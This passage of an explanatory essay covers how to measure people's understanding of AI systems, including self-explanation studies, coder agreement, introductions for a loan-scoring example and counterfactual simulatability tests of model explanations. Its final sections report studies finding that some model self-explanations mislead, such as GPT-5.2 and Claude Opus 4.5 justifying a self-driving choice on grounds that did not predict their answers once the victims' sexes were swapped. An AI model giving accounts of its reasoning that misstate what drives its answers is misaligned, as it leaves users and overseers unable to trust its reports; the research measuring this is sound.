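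Even scoring the support takes a good deal of judgement. Three of the paper's authors scored 34 systems described in published articles. The first two agreed on only about half of the scores, and on 70% after discussing them. After the third joined and they revised the definitions of the levels, pairs of scorers agreed on between 70% and 87%, and a final discussion settled the rest. Because they changed the definitions while scoring, their eventual full agreement doesn't show that new scorers would agree. Some published scores are also hard to reconcile. Two image-search systems let users mark which results belonged to a category, but one scored 6 and the other 7.

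The scorecard is more useful as a list of things to try. None of the 34 systems got a final score of 5, although one that scored 6 also explained its failures. A lender that already shows applicants its formula could ask whether knowing when the formula goes wrong would also help them.

### Robots in the mud

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested whether self-explanation helps people learn a robot's policy, the rules that determine what it does in each situation. In one of two computer games, a taxi had to collect and deliver a package. Every action carried a penalty, driving through mud added to it, and passing through a recharge station earned a reward. Participants saw coloured shapes instead of mud and recharge stations, so they had to work out the penalties and rewards from the taxi's behaviour.

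The 39 online participants watched demonstrations and took practice tests with feedback. The control group predicted the robot's route, and a second group also explained their predictions in a text box. A third group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the right one. Narayan took the wrong routes from mistakes many people had made in an earlier study, such as cutting through the mud to save a few moves.

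The groups' predictions did not differ significantly, either straight after training or in a second test 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan nevertheless concludes that explaining and seeing mistakes improved retention, because both groups that explained got slightly more routes right in the second test and the control group got slightly fewer. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59).

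Only 30 people returned for the second test. Five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group dropped out, compared with two of the 14 in the control group, so those who remained in the self-explanation group may have been unusually motivated. The study was also small enough that it could have missed a real benefit. Narayan estimates that similar studies would need 20 to 40 people in each group.

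Some participants wrote very brief or nonsensical explanations, so they probably didn't explain anything to themselves despite being prompted to. The eighth-graders had an experimenter beside them who asked what they meant when they were vague, but people typing into a box can easily enter a few words and move on.

### Explaining a subject back to a chatbot

A related question is whether students who use a chatbot to learn about a subject understand that subject. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, gave each of 85 people one of four chatbots. One answered questions in the usual way. Another also asked users to explain its answers in their own words, and gave them feedback. A third challenged users with counterarguments, and the fourth gave them hints instead of solutions. Participants used their chatbot to learn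 about an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins.

People who explained the answers back scored an average of 2.36 out of 3 on the concept, compared with 1.90 for those who used the ordinary chatbot. After correction for multiple comparisons, neither this difference (p = 0.073) nor the difference on the puzzle (p = 0.097) was significant. The estimated benefits were fairly large, at about 0.7 standard deviations, so a bigger study would be worthwhile. The clearest result was that the hints significantly improved puzzle scores (p = 0.002).

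Even a significant result would not have isolated the effect of explaining. The ordinary chatbot gave longer answers than the other three and lacked their quizzes and summaries. Participants who were asked to explain the answers back did so only about once per task, and some mistook the prompt to explain for part of the chatbot's answer.

Eleftheriou and colleagues also claim that explaining brought perceived understanding closest to actual understanding. On the concept task, people with the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 on average, and those who explained rated theirs at 4.32. The explainers' lower ratings and higher scores fit the claim, but group averages can't show whether the individuals who felt most confident knew the most. The paper also describes the explainers as underconfident, but their average rating was 83% of the way up the scale and their average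 score was 79% of the maximum, so this crude comparison gives no sign of underconfidence.

### Getting at a mental model

Researchers can also use self-explanation as a test, by asking people how the AI system works and comparing their answers with how it really works. In *thinking aloud*, people say what they are thinking while they use the system. This can reveal where a misunderstanding began, as when one of Chromik and colleagues' participants decided early on that credit history determined everything. Ideally, thinking aloud records only thoughts that people would have had anyway, but it can easily turn into explaining. The 1989 physics study describes its recordings as talk-aloud protocols, although the researchers invited students to explain each line.

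Written accounts are cheaper to collect, and hundreds of people can write them at once. But a missing statement is hard to interpret. Someone who doesn't mention the lender's cutoff may not know about it, or may think it too obvious to write down. Specific questions make omissions easier to interpret. In the 1994 study, students discussed 23 terms, and for each one they had to consider what it was, where in the body it was found, what it was made of, what it did and what it was for.

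Diagrams suit people who find writing difficult. The same students drew the path of blood on an outline of the body, making sure it passed through the heart, lungs, brain, feet and hands. An applicant could draw arrows from income, missed payments and years in the job to the score, and mark each with a plus or minus. Thicker arrows could show stronger effects, but a rule such as "approve at 5 or more" is harder to draw.

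In *teaching back*, users explain the system to someone else. The listener can ask what a vague phrase means, which often shows whether the user had a specific idea in mind. However, a question such as "And what if the person earned more?" may lead the user to think about income for the first time.

### Scoring two accounts of the lender

To score an account, the researcher first writes down what an expert would say and divides it into separate statements. Suppose two people have tried out made-up applicants on the lender's website, which shows the score and decision for each one. The first person writes:

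> The lender weighs up each applicant's finances. A higher income and a longer time in the job count in the applicant's favour, while missed payments indicate risk and count against them. Anyone who has missed a payment is therefore refused.

The second writes:

> more pay helps. a missed payment takes off 5 so youd need 25 grand more to make up for it. need 5 to get the loan

| Expert's statement | First account | Second account |
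|---|---|---|
| Higher income raises the score | Yes | Yes |
| More years in the job raise the score | Yes | Not mentioned |
| A missed payment lowers the score | Yes | Yes |
| Other strengths can make up for a missed payment | Contradicted | Yes |
| A missed payment costs as many points as £25,000 of income adds | Not mentioned | Yes |
| The lender approves scores of 5 or more | Not mentioned | Yes |

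The first account contains three of the six statements and one error, and the second contains five and no errors. They also lead to different predictions for an applicant who earns £60,000, has missed one payment and has spent two years in the job. This applicant scores 12 − 5 + 2 = 9, but the first person would wrongly expect a refusal.

Counting statements treats them as equally important, which they may not be. Applicant A needs to know the cutoff more than whether a higher income helps, which most people would guess anyway. The researcher should therefore decide on any weights before reading the answers. Reporting errors separately from omissions also helps, because an applicant who leaves out the effect of other strengths may still look it up, while one who is sure there is no effect may never apply again.

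In the 1994 study, the researchers compared each test answer with a template of ideal answers and gave it up to 6 points. They also coded what students said while reading, counting inferences that went beyond the text but not paraphrases. Saying that the septum "separates" the heart instead of "divides" it was a paraphrase, while saying that it kept the blood from mixing was an inference. A second, more detailed round of this coding took 200 hours of work.

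Counting the inferences people make shows how actively they are thinking, but evaluating an explanation of an AI system also requires checking whether each inference is true. The false inference "Anyone who has missed a payment is therefore refused" would count the same as a correct one, because both go beyond the facts given.

### Whether two coders agree

Coders can disagree even about short answers. When the second person writes "need 5 to get the loan", one coder may accept this as the cutoff, while another objects that the writer never says 5 of what. Researchers usually have two people code some of the same answers independently, and then calculate how often they agree. The simple percentage can mislead, because two coders who hardly read the answers would still agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

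kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders read 50 accounts and decide whether each mentions the cutoff. Each coder says yes to 25 accounts, and they agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%. Two coders who each said yes at random half the time would both say yes in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both say no in another 25%, so they would agree on 50%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

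Now suppose they look for something that few people mention, such as the £25,000. Each coder says yes to only seven accounts, and they again agree on 40 of the 50. Chance agreement is 0.14 × 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.76, because both coders say no so often. Kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.17. The coders agree mostly on accounts that obviously don't mention the £25,000, and rarely on which ones do.

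Narayan used kappa to check the coding of the explanations in the robot study. Two coders sorted them into five types, such as weighing costs against rewards, copying earlier demonstrations and restating the task. They agreed on 78% of the 72 explanations that both coded, with a kappa of 0.63, which Narayan calls moderate. In the chatbot study, a single researcher marked the open-ended answers against a scheme prepared in advance. A scheme makes marking less arbitrary, but a second marker is needed to measure how much arbitrariness remains.

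Coders should calculate their agreement before they discuss the answers. With the scorecard, agreement rose from about half to 100% after the scorers discussed everything. Discussion is a good way to settle the final codes, but agreement reached this way is weak evidence of how clear the coding rules are.

Even perfect agreement doesn't prove that the codes reflect understanding, because both coders could be impressed by the same empty phrase. One check is to compare the codes with another test. In the robot study, the 15 people who mostly wrote about costs and rewards generally predicted the robot's routes better than the 10 who mostly wrote other kinds of explanation. This is encouraging, but the groups are very small, and it is unclear whether that way of reasoning improved the predictions. People who had already worked out the costs would naturally write about them. The check can also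 fail for individuals, since some people predict well but state the wrong rule.

### A test that teaches

Using self-explanation as a test is a problem because explaining a system may improve people's understanding of it. The experiments on learning suggest that explaining can raise scores by several points. In Chromik and colleagues' study, everyone wrote about the model before answering the prediction questions, so their low scores might have been even lower without the writing.

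Asking everybody to write does not solve the problem. Suppose the lender randomly divides people into four groups. Two groups read the letter with feature contributions and two get no letter, and one group of each kind writes an account before predicting the lender's decisions. These are invented results:

| | No written account | Written account first |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | 50% | 52% |
| Letter | 60% | 70% |

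The letter raises accuracy by 10 points among people who don't write anything and by 18 points among those who do, because writing helps people more when they have something to explain. A researcher who asked everyone to write an explanation would find the 18-point effect, but most applicants read their letter without writing about it, so they would gain only 10. Comparing people who read and wrote with people who did neither would overstate the letter's effect even more, at 20 points.

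If people predict decisions first and explain the system afterwards, writing the explanation can't affect their predictions, but the prediction questions may affect what they write. Someone who has just seen five applicants with different numbers of missed payments is likely to mention missed payments. Collecting predictions from some people and written accounts from others avoids both effects, but then the researcher can't compare what any one person wrote with what they predicted.

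If writing helps, the lender could ask every applicant to explain the letter back, perhaps on the website where they read it. The request would then be part of the explanation under evaluation, so its benefit would count towards the result. The study should use the same prompt that applicants would see, because people may respond differently to a box on a website than to a researcher sitting beside them, waiting for an answer.

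### Knowing and writing well

The first account of the lender is longer and better written than the second. A marker who gave an overall grade might well prefer it, even though its author would make worse predictions. Scoring separate statements reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, because people who write more have more chances to include something correct, and a confident writer may list every feature they can think of. In an online study, participants could also have a language model write the account.

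Self-explanations can also understate what people know, because some people know more than they can put into words. The chatbot study was in English and drew on students from universities in several European countries, so Eleftheriou and colleagues adjusted the time for each task to how well participants knew English. Extra time may help someone finish an answer, but it won't make up for missing vocabulary. Letting people speak or draw gives them another way to show what they know, as long as the coder looks for the same statements in every format.

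If the researcher assigns the letters at random, good writers should be spread fairly evenly among the groups. Writing skill will then make the results noisier, but it won't systematically favour one letter. Randomisation doesn't help when the lender wants to know whether a particular applicant has understood, or whether graduates understand the letter better than other people. In those cases, the researcher could first ask everyone to explain something familiar and unrelated to loans, such as how they get to work. If someone writes as little about their commute as about the loan, the short answer may reflect how they write rather than how well they understood.

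## Introductions given before an explanation

Even a good writer may be unable to explain the lender's letter, because understanding it requires too much background knowledge. Applicant A may think the system checks for fraud and read the refusal as an accusation. A may count a payment that arrived a day late as missed when the lender doesn't, or think −5 is the fixed penalty for missing two payments. Unless someone tells A that the system ignores other debts, A has little reason to suspect that it makes mistakes.

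An introduction gives people background before they read an explanation of a single decision. It may include a general description of how the system works, which is itself a kind of explanation, so introductions and explanations can overlap.

### What early explanations left out

Some explanations from the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, AI programs that reasoned from rules written by people, relied on background knowledge that a user might lack. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule from Mycin, a program for diagnosing infections. Under this rule, if a patient has an infection and lives in California's San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. Mycin could display the rule as its reason, but it had no information about why living there mattered. A doctor who didn't know that a fungus in the valley's soil causes infections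 would learn little from the rule. Mycin's developers had assumed that doctors would already know such things, and the missing information became a concern when researchers tried to use the rules for teaching.

Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) argue in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that an algorithm's raw output is rarely a useful explanation by itself and needs instructions, tutorials or comparisons around it. They cite a 2020 experiment by Alam with a simulated diagnosis system. Explanations of single decisions made people more satisfied at the time, while general explanations affected how well people felt they understood the system at the end. Both results are based on people's ratings, so they can't show which kind of explanation taught people more.

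### Teaching through cases

In 2011 Mueller and Klein proposed that people should learn about intelligent software through experience. Users would try the tool, watch it succeed and fail, and find its *boundary conditions*, the limits beyond which it stops working well. They would gradually build up a picture of the whole system from individual cases. Users need to see failures because good decisions alone don't show where those limits are.

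Mueller and colleagues (2021) warn that randomly chosen examples may not help at all. They recommend contrasting cases, because if two cases differ in only one respect and get different decisions, that difference must be the cause. At the lender, the most useful pairs have one case on each side of the cutoff. People interviewed for *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), a study of explanations of software tests, likewise wanted more pairs of examples close to the point where a program's behaviour changes, though they might not have learned more from them.

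Cases can also give people practice. MIT News describes a method of *onboarding* (introducing new users to a system) in which people answer questions with an AI's help. For example, they might read a dense passage from a botany textbook and decide which of two plants is native to more continents. They can click a button to let the AI answer, but can't see its answer beforehand, so they must decide based on what they believe about the AI. Afterwards they see the correct answer, an explanation of the AI's choice, and two contrasting examples that explain why the AI was right or wrong. This teaches people when to rely on an AI, which is a narrower skill than knowing how it works.

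The lender could adapt the method by asking people to guess its decision on someone who earns £20,000, has missed no payments and has spent three years in their job. Many would expect a refusal because the income is low, but the score is 4 − 0 + 3 = 7 and the lender approves the loan. The first contrasting case halves the income, which lowers the score to 5, still enough for approval. The second keeps the income at £20,000 but adds one missed payment, which lowers the score to 2.

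People who learn only from cases have to find the rule themselves, and they may remember a striking case instead, as some of Chromik and colleagues' participants did. Linja's dissertation *Explicit Rule Learning* (2023), supervised by Mueller, designed tutorials that state the rule outright. Learners study cards, each with a rule about the AI's behaviour, then practise with feedback and take a test. For a tutorial on Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, Linja collected problems that drivers had reported on social media. A lender could use the complaints it receives to find AI failures to cover in a tutorial.

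The writer of an introduction should first decide what readers should be able to do after reading it. In *A Learning Approach for Increasing AI Literacy Via XAI in Informal Settings*, Sneirson, Chai and Howley surveyed 33 designers of interactive explanations of AI and interviewed nine. All nine said learning goals had influenced their designs, but six judged success by praise and public response. One admitted they did not know how to measure success, but said people liked the explanations on Twitter.

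### An introduction to the lender

Applicant A should be able to read the numbers in the letter, judge whether a change would be enough for approval, and recognise a wrongful refusal. This invented introduction aims at those three abilities:

> We use a computer program to decide whether to offer you a loan. It works out points separately for your yearly income, the number of payments you have missed and your time in your current job, then adds them up and approves a total of 5 or more. More income and more time in the job raise your score, and missed payments lower it. Your letter compares you with our average applicant, who earns £40,000, has missed one payment, has been in the job for three years and scores 6. For example, "income +4" means your income earned you four points more than the average applicant's did. Two people each earned £40,000 and had missed one payment. One had been in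 the job for two years, scored 5 and got a loan. The other had been in the job for one year, scored 4 and was refused. The program makes mistakes. It does not look at debts to other lenders, so it approved someone who scored 14 but could not repay us. It also refused someone who scored 3 instead of 8 because their record included a stranger's missed payment. You can tell us if your record is wrong.

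The introduction should prevent several of the mistakes that an exam on the contributions letter would reveal:

| Question | Right answer from the letter alone | Right answer with the introduction | Mistake to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A earned more, would the score rise or fall? | Cannot tell | Rise | Taking "income −2" to mean that income counts against A |
| Would one fewer missed payment have been enough? | Cannot tell | Yes | Splitting the −5 evenly between A's two missed payments |
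| Would the lender approve another applicant who has missed one payment? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Believing that any missed payment leads to refusal |

A can now answer the second question because the introduction says how many payments the average applicant has missed and that the program adds up separate points for each feature. A still can't tell whether £20,000 more income would be enough, because neither the introduction nor the letter gives the points for an income of £50,000.

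The introduction changes the right answers to two of the three questions, which makes it harder to compare people who read it with people who didn't. If the examiner marks everyone by the answers that are right for the letter alone, the best-informed readers lose marks for correct reasoning. Asking people to predict the lender's decisions about new applicants avoids this, because the lender's actual decision is the right answer whatever they have read.

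An introduction can also go out of date. Google PAIR's *Mental Models*, a guide for designers, notes that AI systems can change over time and asks how to introduce them to users at first and later on. Even with the same formula, the lender's letters would change if its average applicant earned £45,000 instead of £40,000. A's income contribution would go from −2 to −3, and an applicant who relied on the old introduction would misread the new figure.

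### Fifteen more minutes on a music recommender

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) tested how much people learn from an introduction to AuPair, an internet radio service. Listeners started a station by naming an artist and could then adjust it, for example by saying that a song was too mellow or that they preferred garage rock. The 62 participants were aged 18 to 35, and only one reported any familiarity with computer science. A researcher gave 32 of them a 15-minute tutorial on how to use the service. The other 30 had the same tutorial and another 15 minutes on how the service worked internally, such as how it determined which artists were similar.

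Everyone then answered six multiple-choice questions. Each described a goal, such as getting a station to play more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Participants also said how many of the options they could rule out, which gave each answer a confidence weight from 1 to 4:

score = sum of (+1 if right, −1 if wrong) × confidence weight

Scores could range from −24 to +24. Someone with four right answers weighted 3 each and two wrong answers weighted 2 each would score 12 − 4 = 8.

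Participants used the service at home and answered the same questions again on the fifth day. Those with the longer tutorial scored significantly higher both times (p = 0.004 and p < 0.001), and neither group's average changed significantly between the two tests. Judging by the published test statistics, the gap was about 0.8 standard deviations on the first day and 1.0 on the fifth. This is good evidence that the advantage lasted at least a few days, although some people may have remembered their earlier answers.

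Their confidence changed more than their scores did. Participants rated how sure they were that their own account of the recommender was accurate, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Average confidence | First day | Fifth day |
|---|---|---|
| Short tutorial | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| Longer tutorial | 5.6 | 5.3 |

After five days of use, people who had the short tutorial were about as confident as those who had the longer one, but they still knew less. A researcher who collected only confidence ratings on the fifth day would have concluded that the longer tutorial made no difference.

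It is less clear why the longer tutorial worked. Kulesza and colleagues chose its extra material by describing how the recommender would respond to everything a user could do, and the test questions were about the same kinds of action. Another 15 minutes of practice with the controls might also have raised scores. The tutorials were live sessions with slides, demonstrations and hands-on practice, so a page of text on a lender's website might achieve much less.

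The wider benefits were modest. People given the longer tutorial were not significantly more satisfied with their playlists. Of these 30 people, 22 gained confidence with computers in general, compared with 16 of the 32 given the short tutorial. Kulesza and colleagues report this difference as significant, but their test compared the 22 with an even split. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

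### Practice after a physics video

An introduction with practice cases could make people more realistic about what they know, even if it teaches them nothing new. The closest evidence comes from a study of physics, not AI. In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) showed future primary school teachers in Germany a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy. In the first of two experiments, 88 students then had 30 minutes to apply the video's four main points to new examples, such as a car driving uphill. Another 96 only watched the video.

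| First experiment | Video and task | Video only |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test about a month before | 39% | 39% |
| Knowledge test afterwards | 49% | 50% |
| Perceived understanding after the video (1 to 5) | 3.60 | 3.59 |
| Perceived understanding after the task (1 to 5) | 3.30 | – |

The task lowered students' perceived understanding but made no measurable difference to their knowledge, even though the students who did it had more time and could watch the video again. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer conclude that it reduced the illusion of understanding. Since both groups got only about half of the questions right, the lower ratings were probably more realistic.

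Part of the fall may have come from a change in the rating scale. Some statements about the video were replaced with statements about the task, such as whether it was easy to understand, and students would rate a demanding task lower on these regardless of how much they thought they knew about energy. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer also point out that ratings and test scores correlated more strongly after the task (0.36) than among students who only watched the video (0.21). With groups of this size, a difference that large could easily be due to chance.

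The second experiment compared the demanding task with an easier one, in which students restated the video's content. Perceived understanding fell from 3.57 to 3.21 after the demanding task and from 3.70 to 3.53 after the easier one. This suggests that applying an idea to new cases exposes more gaps in understanding than restating it does, although the changed statements could explain some of the difference.

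It is uncertain whether the benefits lasted. About a month later, ratings and knowledge were correlated among students who had done either task (0.50), but not among those who had only watched the video (0.03). Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer take this as evidence of a lasting improvement in self-assessment. But only 48 students from the three groups took the follow-up test, too few to establish that the two correlations really differ. The students who only watched the video had also started with less knowledge (29%, compared with 41% and 44% in the task groups). In their discussion, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer mistakenly treat these students as having started with more knowledge, and suggest that this made them more critical of themselves.

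If practice cases made the lender's applicants less confident, that might stop some of them from reapplying too soon, but it would not show that they had learned how the lender decides.

### Crossing introductions with explanations

AuPair didn't explain its individual song choices, so Kulesza and colleagues' study can't show whether an introduction helps people to use explanations of single outputs. To find out, the lender could randomly divide people into four groups. Everyone sees the same ten applicants and the lender's decisions. Two groups also see the feature contributions for each applicant, and one group of each kind reads the introduction first. All four groups then predict the decisions on 20 new applicants without any explanations. These results are invented:

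| Correct predictions | Decisions only | Decisions and contributions |
|---|---|---|
| No introduction | 55% | 58% |
| Introduction | 63% | 76% |

The contributions raise accuracy by 3 points among people who haven't read the introduction and by 13 points among those who have. The difference between these two gains is called an *interaction*:

interaction = (76 − 63) − (58 − 55) = 10 points

A positive interaction means that the introduction and the contributions each help more when people also have the other, probably because people need the introduction to make sense of the contributions. A lender that tested the contributions without an introduction would see a gain of only 3 points and might drop them. Comparing people who got both with people who got neither would show a gain of 21 points, which overstates the effect of the contributions.

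If the group given both had scored 66%, the interaction would be zero. The introduction would add 8 points and the contributions 3, whether or not people had the other. A score of 64% would make the interaction −2. This might happen because the introduction had already taught people most of what they could learn from the contributions. The interaction can also be negative because the test is too easy. If the introduction alone brings people to 95%, the contributions can't add more than 5 points.

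Both groups that get the introduction should read the same text, including the paragraph on how to read the numbers, even though one group will never see those numbers. The introduction shouldn't include practice cases with contributions, because they would give explanations to the group meant to see only decisions. Any screening questions should come before the introduction.

An interaction takes more people to measure precisely than a simple difference, because it combines the random error of four averages instead of two. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and each group has 50 people. The 95% margin of error is about 6 points for the difference between two groups, but about 8 points for the interaction. Reducing the interaction's margin to 6 points would take 100 people in each group.

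## Language models as test-takers

An experiment with 400 people is expensive, and the lender would have to repeat it whenever it rewrote its letter. Some researchers therefore have a language model take the test instead. They have mostly used this method to test the explanations that models give for their own answers.

The test is a form of counterfactual simulation. This example comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026):

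1. GPT-5.2 reads the profile of a saleswoman who has been at her company for two years or less, and predicts that she will leave soon. It gives her short time there as the strongest reason.
2. The researchers change the profile. She now has a postgraduate degree and has been there for three to five years.
3. A second model, the *predictor*, sees both profiles and GPT-5.2's first answer, and predicts GPT-5.2's answer to the new profile.
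4. The predictor does this again with GPT-5.2's explanation in view.
5. GPT-5.2 answers the new question itself, and the researchers compare.

GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and all five predictors in the study anticipated this when they had the explanation. The simulatability gain is accuracy in step 4 minus accuracy in step 3, measured over thousands of such cases.

### Precision and generality

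Chen, Zhong and colleagues say their paper *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) was the first to test free-form written explanations by counterfactual simulation. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon in it, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. This explanation was sensible, but it would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, and GPT-4 said the opposite.

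For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions. People or models then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. Questions it didn't settle dropped out, and the rest gave two measures:

precision = share of the remaining questions that the AI answers as its explanation implies

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of remaining questions

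Suppose an explanation implies answers to three of five related questions, and the AI gives the implied answer to two of those three. Precision is then 67%. If the three possible pairs of those questions have similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the average similarity is 0.6 and generality is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. An explanation about pork would have lower generality than one about all meat, because it applies only to questions about pork.

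Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on tasks with two possible answers, which Chen and colleagues consider low. Reasoning written before the answer (*chain of thought*) was not substantially more precise than a justification written afterwards. Precision also did not correlate with how plausible people found an explanation. The measure does detect very bad explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

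Precision has no baseline, however. Someone who has seen only GPT-4's answer that a BLT is hard to find in Casablanca, and not its explanation, might still guess its answer about pork belly. If readers could predict 75% of the answers without the explanations, a precision of 80% with them would be a gain of only 5 percentage points.

### News summaries and medical suggestions

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to longer outputs in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so they split each explanation into separate points, such as "include the key event". Student annotators then checked whether each point appeared in what GPT-4 Turbo wrote about a different article or patient.

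| Average scores from human annotators | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries, reasoning first | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| News summaries, justification afterwards | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Medical suggestions, reasoning first | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Medical suggestions, justification afterwards | 0.59 | 0.26 |

Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped people predict the summaries but left much room for improvement with the medical suggestions. They think a model summarises any article in much the same way, whereas its medical advice depends on details. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but to stop taking a high-caffeine supplement if they mention one.

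The medical result is fairly convincing, although GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations into points, compared with 96% of the news ones. Precision rose to 1.00 when GPT-4 Turbo was given its earlier explanation to follow. This suggests the scores were low because the model normally departed from what it had written.

The claim that explanations helped with news is weaker, because the study had no condition without explanations. Most people would expect a news summary to mention the key event. The prompt also required the model to describe its approach in abstract terms and included a threat of heavy penalties for specifics, which encourages points that are true of nearly any summary.

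### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues included a baseline. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six datasets described people such as patients, employees and bank customers, and the seventh contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the first six, the altered case was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. This avoided impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

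The 18 models that wrote explanations came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Mayne and colleagues averaged the results of five predictor models. A predictor couldn't do well just by knowing the true answers, because the models were often wrong. GPT-5.2, for instance, answered about 67% of questions correctly on the six datasets that had right answers.

An explanation can't improve a prediction that is already correct, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

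normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, meaning the number of wrong predictions fell by 30%. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30. A negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

| Model that wrote the explanations | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalised gain |
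|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (lowest) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B (highest) | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

All 18 models wrote explanations that improved predictions on average, with normalised gains from 11% to 37%. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but a small Gemma model did better than every commercial model. Gains varied widely by subject, averaging 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse (−30%).

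No explanation could have brought the score to 100%, because language models don't always give the same answer to the same question. A predictor that always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most common answer would have scored 78%. The actual score was 36%, so inconsistent answers account for only part of the shortfall.

The normalised gain still depends on which model takes the test. With Qwen 3 32B as the predictor, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalised gain of 34%. With Gemini 3 Flash, it rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalised gain of 23%. Gemini 3 Flash made far fewer predictions, so some of the difference may come from the questions. The five predictors largely agreed on which models' explanations were more useful, so the rankings are more reliable than the size of the gain.

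Some of the gain also came from reducing the predictors' tendency to predict that a model's answer would change when it didn't. When the answer stayed the same, they made this error in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it. People without this tendency would have less to gain from the explanation.

### Explanations written by another model

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor, whoever wrote it, by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also answered that the saleswoman would leave, but its explanation mainly cited her low pay in an entry-level job at her age and level of education. Predictors who read this explanation in place of GPT-5.2's all wrongly predicted that GPT-5.2 would again answer that she would leave.

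| Family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than another model's did, and the differences are statistically reliable. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of how they decide. But another model's explanations provided about 90% of the benefit, so most of what the predictors gained did not depend on such knowledge.

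The remaining advantage might not require a model to examine its own decision either. A model that generally gives weight to time in a job will tend both to use it in decisions and to write about it.

### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors got the new answer wrong after reading it. The rate of such explanations ranged from 6% to 15% across the ten models for which they list it, and was highest for the smallest models. GPT-5.2's rate was 7.7%.

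In one of these cases, a self-driving car's brakes had failed. It could continue into a concrete barrier and kill four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into an occupied crossing, and that pedestrians deserve strong protection even when they cross illegally. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and also chose to swerve after the swap.

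Anyone who believed either explanation would have made the same wrong prediction as the predictors. Such cases were usually not about sex or race. When the task was to predict a person's income, changing the person's education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex, race or age did not.

The term "highly misleading" is too strong for some of these cases. The definition doesn't require any predictor to have been correct before reading the explanation, so the count includes answers that all five would have got wrong anyway.

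### How the altered questions change the result

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several facts to answer, and explained their answers. Hong and Roth compared related questions written by language models with four kinds of changes that were more controlled. The table shows how often people correctly predicted GPT-4's answers.

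| Change to the question | Example | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model writes a related question (average of three models) | – | 53% | 53% |
| Reverse an assumption | Could Dustin Hoffman's Oscars replace bowling pins *if they had the same size, shape and weight*? | 36% | 40% |
| Replace a key term | Could a cheetah outrun a *sports car* (instead of a car)? | 76% | 80% |
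| Change a quantity | Do *some* (instead of all) birds fly? | 82% | 84% |
| Add context | *Given that this animal is a large wild tiger*, is it a good pet? | 76% | 82% |

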